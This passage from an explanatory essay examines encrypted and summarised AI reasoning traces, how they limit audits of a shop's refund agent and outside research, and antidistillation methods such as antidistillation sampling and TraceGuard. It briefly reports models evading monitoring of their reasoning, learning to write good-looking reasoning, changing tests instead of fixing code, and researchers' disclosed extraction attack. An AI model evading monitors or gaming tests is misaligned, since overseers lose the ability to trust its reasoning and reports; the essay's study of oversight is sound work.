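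| Summaries and progress updates | Roughly what the reasoning covered | What the summary omitted or got wrong |
| Encrypted thinking blocks | That Claude produced a block after a particular conversation | What the block contains |

The prefix check gives the encrypted blocks some value as evidence. If an employee rewrites a customer's message in the stored conversation, the check should fail when the conversation is sent back to the API. This works only for text before the last block, and only while a model that runs the check can still read that block. The check also can't expose an employee who has a made-up conversation with Claude and stores it in place of the real one.

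Suppose a shop's AI agent refuses a refund and the customer disputes the decision six months later. The shop can produce the refund policy from the system prompt, the purchase date from the order lookup, and the agent's answer, which applies the policy to that date correctly. These records show that the refusal was consistent with the policy, but not that the policy was the reason for it. If the customer suspects that the agent treated her differently because of her name, the shop would do better to rerun the request many times with different names and compare how often the agent refuses.

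The full reasoning wouldn't settle her complaint either. If training rewards or penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to write reasoning that looks good without behaving any better. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that accidental training of this kind gives a misleading picture of current models. An observer might see bad behavior and wrongly conclude that it was unintentional. OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, though largely in tests that instructed them to do so.

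McCanna therefore assumes too much when he describes the hidden text as the reasoning that actually drove the agent. But investigators routinely use imperfect evidence, and a trace in which the agent misreads a date could still help them decide where to look.

Anthropic also defends encryption and the account check on privacy grounds. Privacy is a good reason to keep strangers from using the reasoning in a leaked transcript, but it hardly justifies hiding the text from the account's owner, who has already seen the rest of the conversation. Encryption also creates part of the problem, because owners who can't read the reasoning can't find and delete a card number in it before sharing the log.

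A better privacy argument for summaries is that they can protect other people's secrets. Javaheri and colleagues cite research in which summaries kept models from leaking memorized passwords and API keys. That supports filtering what customers see, but a filter could remove a password and leave the rest of the reasoning readable.

### Checking a summary against its source

Customers can't tell whether a summary is accurate because they never have the original. Hartman and colleagues warn that summarizing a trace can add invented details and obscure key logical steps.

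Suppose that, according to a summary, Claude confirmed the purchase date and found that the kettle was outside the thirty-day limit. The shop can check the tool log to see whether Claude looked up the order. If the log contains no lookup, either Claude assumed a date or the summarizing model added the confirmation, and the shop can't tell which. The shop also can't check claims that leave no outside trace, such as that Claude considered whether the kettle was faulty.

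Small error rates add up over a long session. If, hypothetically, one summary in fifty contained a serious mistake, an agent that produced 40 summaries would have a 55 percent chance of at least one such mistake. Anthropic could measure the real rate, since it has both the full reasoning and the summaries. Publishing it would show customers how far they can rely on summaries in an audit.

### Studying Claude from outside the company

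Researchers who study why models misbehave have the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a model is asked to fix a program and changes the test instead, it may have concluded that the test was wrong, or it may have looked for the easiest way to pass. Outsiders see the same edit either way. If they collect a thousand summaries of Claude's reasoning and few mention the test, they can't tell whether the test was absent from the reasoning or the summarizing model left it out.

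Staff at AI laboratories can read their own models' reasoning, which is how OpenAI's researchers could report that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Outside researchers can't run the equivalent study on a current Claude model, so they depend on Anthropic to look for such problems and publish what it finds, which matters most when the findings would embarrass the company.

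The protections have already limited at least one study. Javaheri and colleagues needed real reasoning traces from commercial models to test whether training on rebuilt reasoning was as good as training on real reasoning. They obtained traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini with an extraction attack that they disclosed to the companies. Google had already blocked the attack on its Gemini models, so the paper has no such comparison for Gemini. As defenses improve, researchers will more often need a company's permission to test them.

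Researchers can instead use open models, whose reasoning anyone can read. These are often good enough for general questions about reasoning models, but they can't show whether Claude has a particular fault. Both experiments on altered traces described below used a teacher model from DeepSeek, one of the labs Anthropic accuses of distillation. McCanna ended his post by wishing that open models would improve faster.

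### Showing altered reasoning

One alternative is to give customers a readable trace that makes poor training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, did this by changing how the teacher picks each token. The defender doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so the method uses a small stand-in, called a proxy. Every possible next token $v$ gets a score:

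$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)$$

$p_T(v)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. $\hat\Delta(v)$ estimates how much worse the proxy would become at a chosen task after training on that token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. The teacher picks each token with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}(v)}$.

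Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher would write "so" with a probability of 60 percent and "thus" with 40 percent. If $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is −0.5 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus", the probabilities become 36 and 64 percent. Either word is fine for a reader, but the teacher now writes the one that helps a student less more often.

Training the proxy on every possible token would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead copied the proxy and shifted the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would also push a student toward being worse at the task, so $\hat\Delta$ is positive.

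The method was tested on school and competition mathematics, with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a student of 3 billion from a different model family. The teacher could stay 70 percent accurate while the student ended up less accurate than before distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random instead had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 percent.

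Accuracy also doesn't measure everything that is lost. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes cases in which the final answer stays correct but the reasoning becomes incoherent, with meaningless tokens or mixed languages. A trace like that is useless to the shop's developer even if every refund decision is right.

Hartman and colleagues tried to avoid both costs with a tool called TraceGuard. The teacher finishes its answer normally, and the tool then deletes sentences from the trace that begin with words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". These often mark the thought anchors where a model plans or expresses doubt. The tool needs no proxy and can't affect the teacher's accuracy. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, with the same teacher and a student of 3 billion parameters, the two methods compared as follows:

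| Traces used for training | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66.9% | 20.9% |
| Antidistillation sampling, weakest setting | 60.0% | 16.2% |
| Antidistillation sampling, middle setting | 53.7% | 15.5% |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest setting | 46.9% | 14.3% |
| TraceGuard, up to 10 sentences deleted | 66.9% | 18.2% |
| TraceGuard, up to 20 sentences deleted | 66.9% | 16.9% |
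| TraceGuard, up to 50 sentences deleted | 66.9% | 15.8% |

At its strongest setting, TraceGuard reduced the student's accuracy by about a quarter. The same student's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 49.2 to 38.2 percent, though deleting up to 10 sentences made almost no difference there. TraceGuard's altered traces also stayed much closer to the original wording than those from antidistillation sampling.

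The strongest setting removed about 35 percent of the text on MATH, including the parts an investigator would most like to read. In the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 5, the tool would delete the sentence identifying the model's mistake, so the trace would go from 47 to "So I subtract 6 again and get 41" with no explanation. If the refund agent wrote "Wait, this order may be from March", the tool would delete that sentence too.

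Other methods rewrite the reasoning more gently. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) keeps the teacher model's answer unchanged but presents the reasoning in a more complex way, to distract a student model from its core. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) targets the teacher's self-talk, which contains little information but has an outsized effect on training because student models predict it poorly. In its tests, which included human judgment, the rewritten traces kept the original information. That may be enough for someone following a proof, but an auditor could still object, because a model's doubt about a customer's honesty is also self-talk.

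Altered traces would probably not stop a serious lab either. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at a low level, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10 percent, and at a mild level, which reduced it by 30 percent. Students trained on these traces did worse at first, but after reinforcement learning they almost caught up with a student trained on normal traces. Hartman and colleagues measured their students before any reinforcement learning, so TraceGuard's effect might also fade after it.

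According to Javaheri and colleagues, any processed trace that keeps the original's meaning lets a distiller rebuild something close enough to learn from, but removing that meaning also harms honest readers. The researchers are more hopeful about defenses that examine many related requests together. A company that could recognize a distillation campaign as it happened would have less reason to hide reasoning from everyone else, but distillers spread their requests over many accounts to avoid detection.

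### Giving some people full access

The other option is to let only selected people read the original reasoning. Anthropic no longer advertises full reasoning to customers, though McCanna's post suggests that the documentation still mentioned an enterprise agreement in June 2026. Researchers may still get access to the retired Sonnet 3.7, but that model is a poor guide to Fable 5.2.

Anthropic could decrypt individual sessions on request for debugging and audits. The customer already stores the encrypted blocks, so it could send in those from the twelve refund conversations. If each account could have 20 sessions decrypted a year, with 40 blocks per session, it would receive 800 reasoning traces. That is harmless for one shop, but the 273 accounts that Zhipu allegedly used would receive 218,400. Anthropic would therefore have to apply the limit to verified organizations instead of accounts.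 Verification would take staff time and probably exclude many small developers.

Researchers need more traces than a shop does, but they don't necessarily need to keep copies. They could read the traces on computers that Anthropic controls, under an agreement that lets them publish results without the company's approval. A team could compare a few thousand summaries with the reasoning behind them and release only the error rate, which would help every customer without giving anyone training data.
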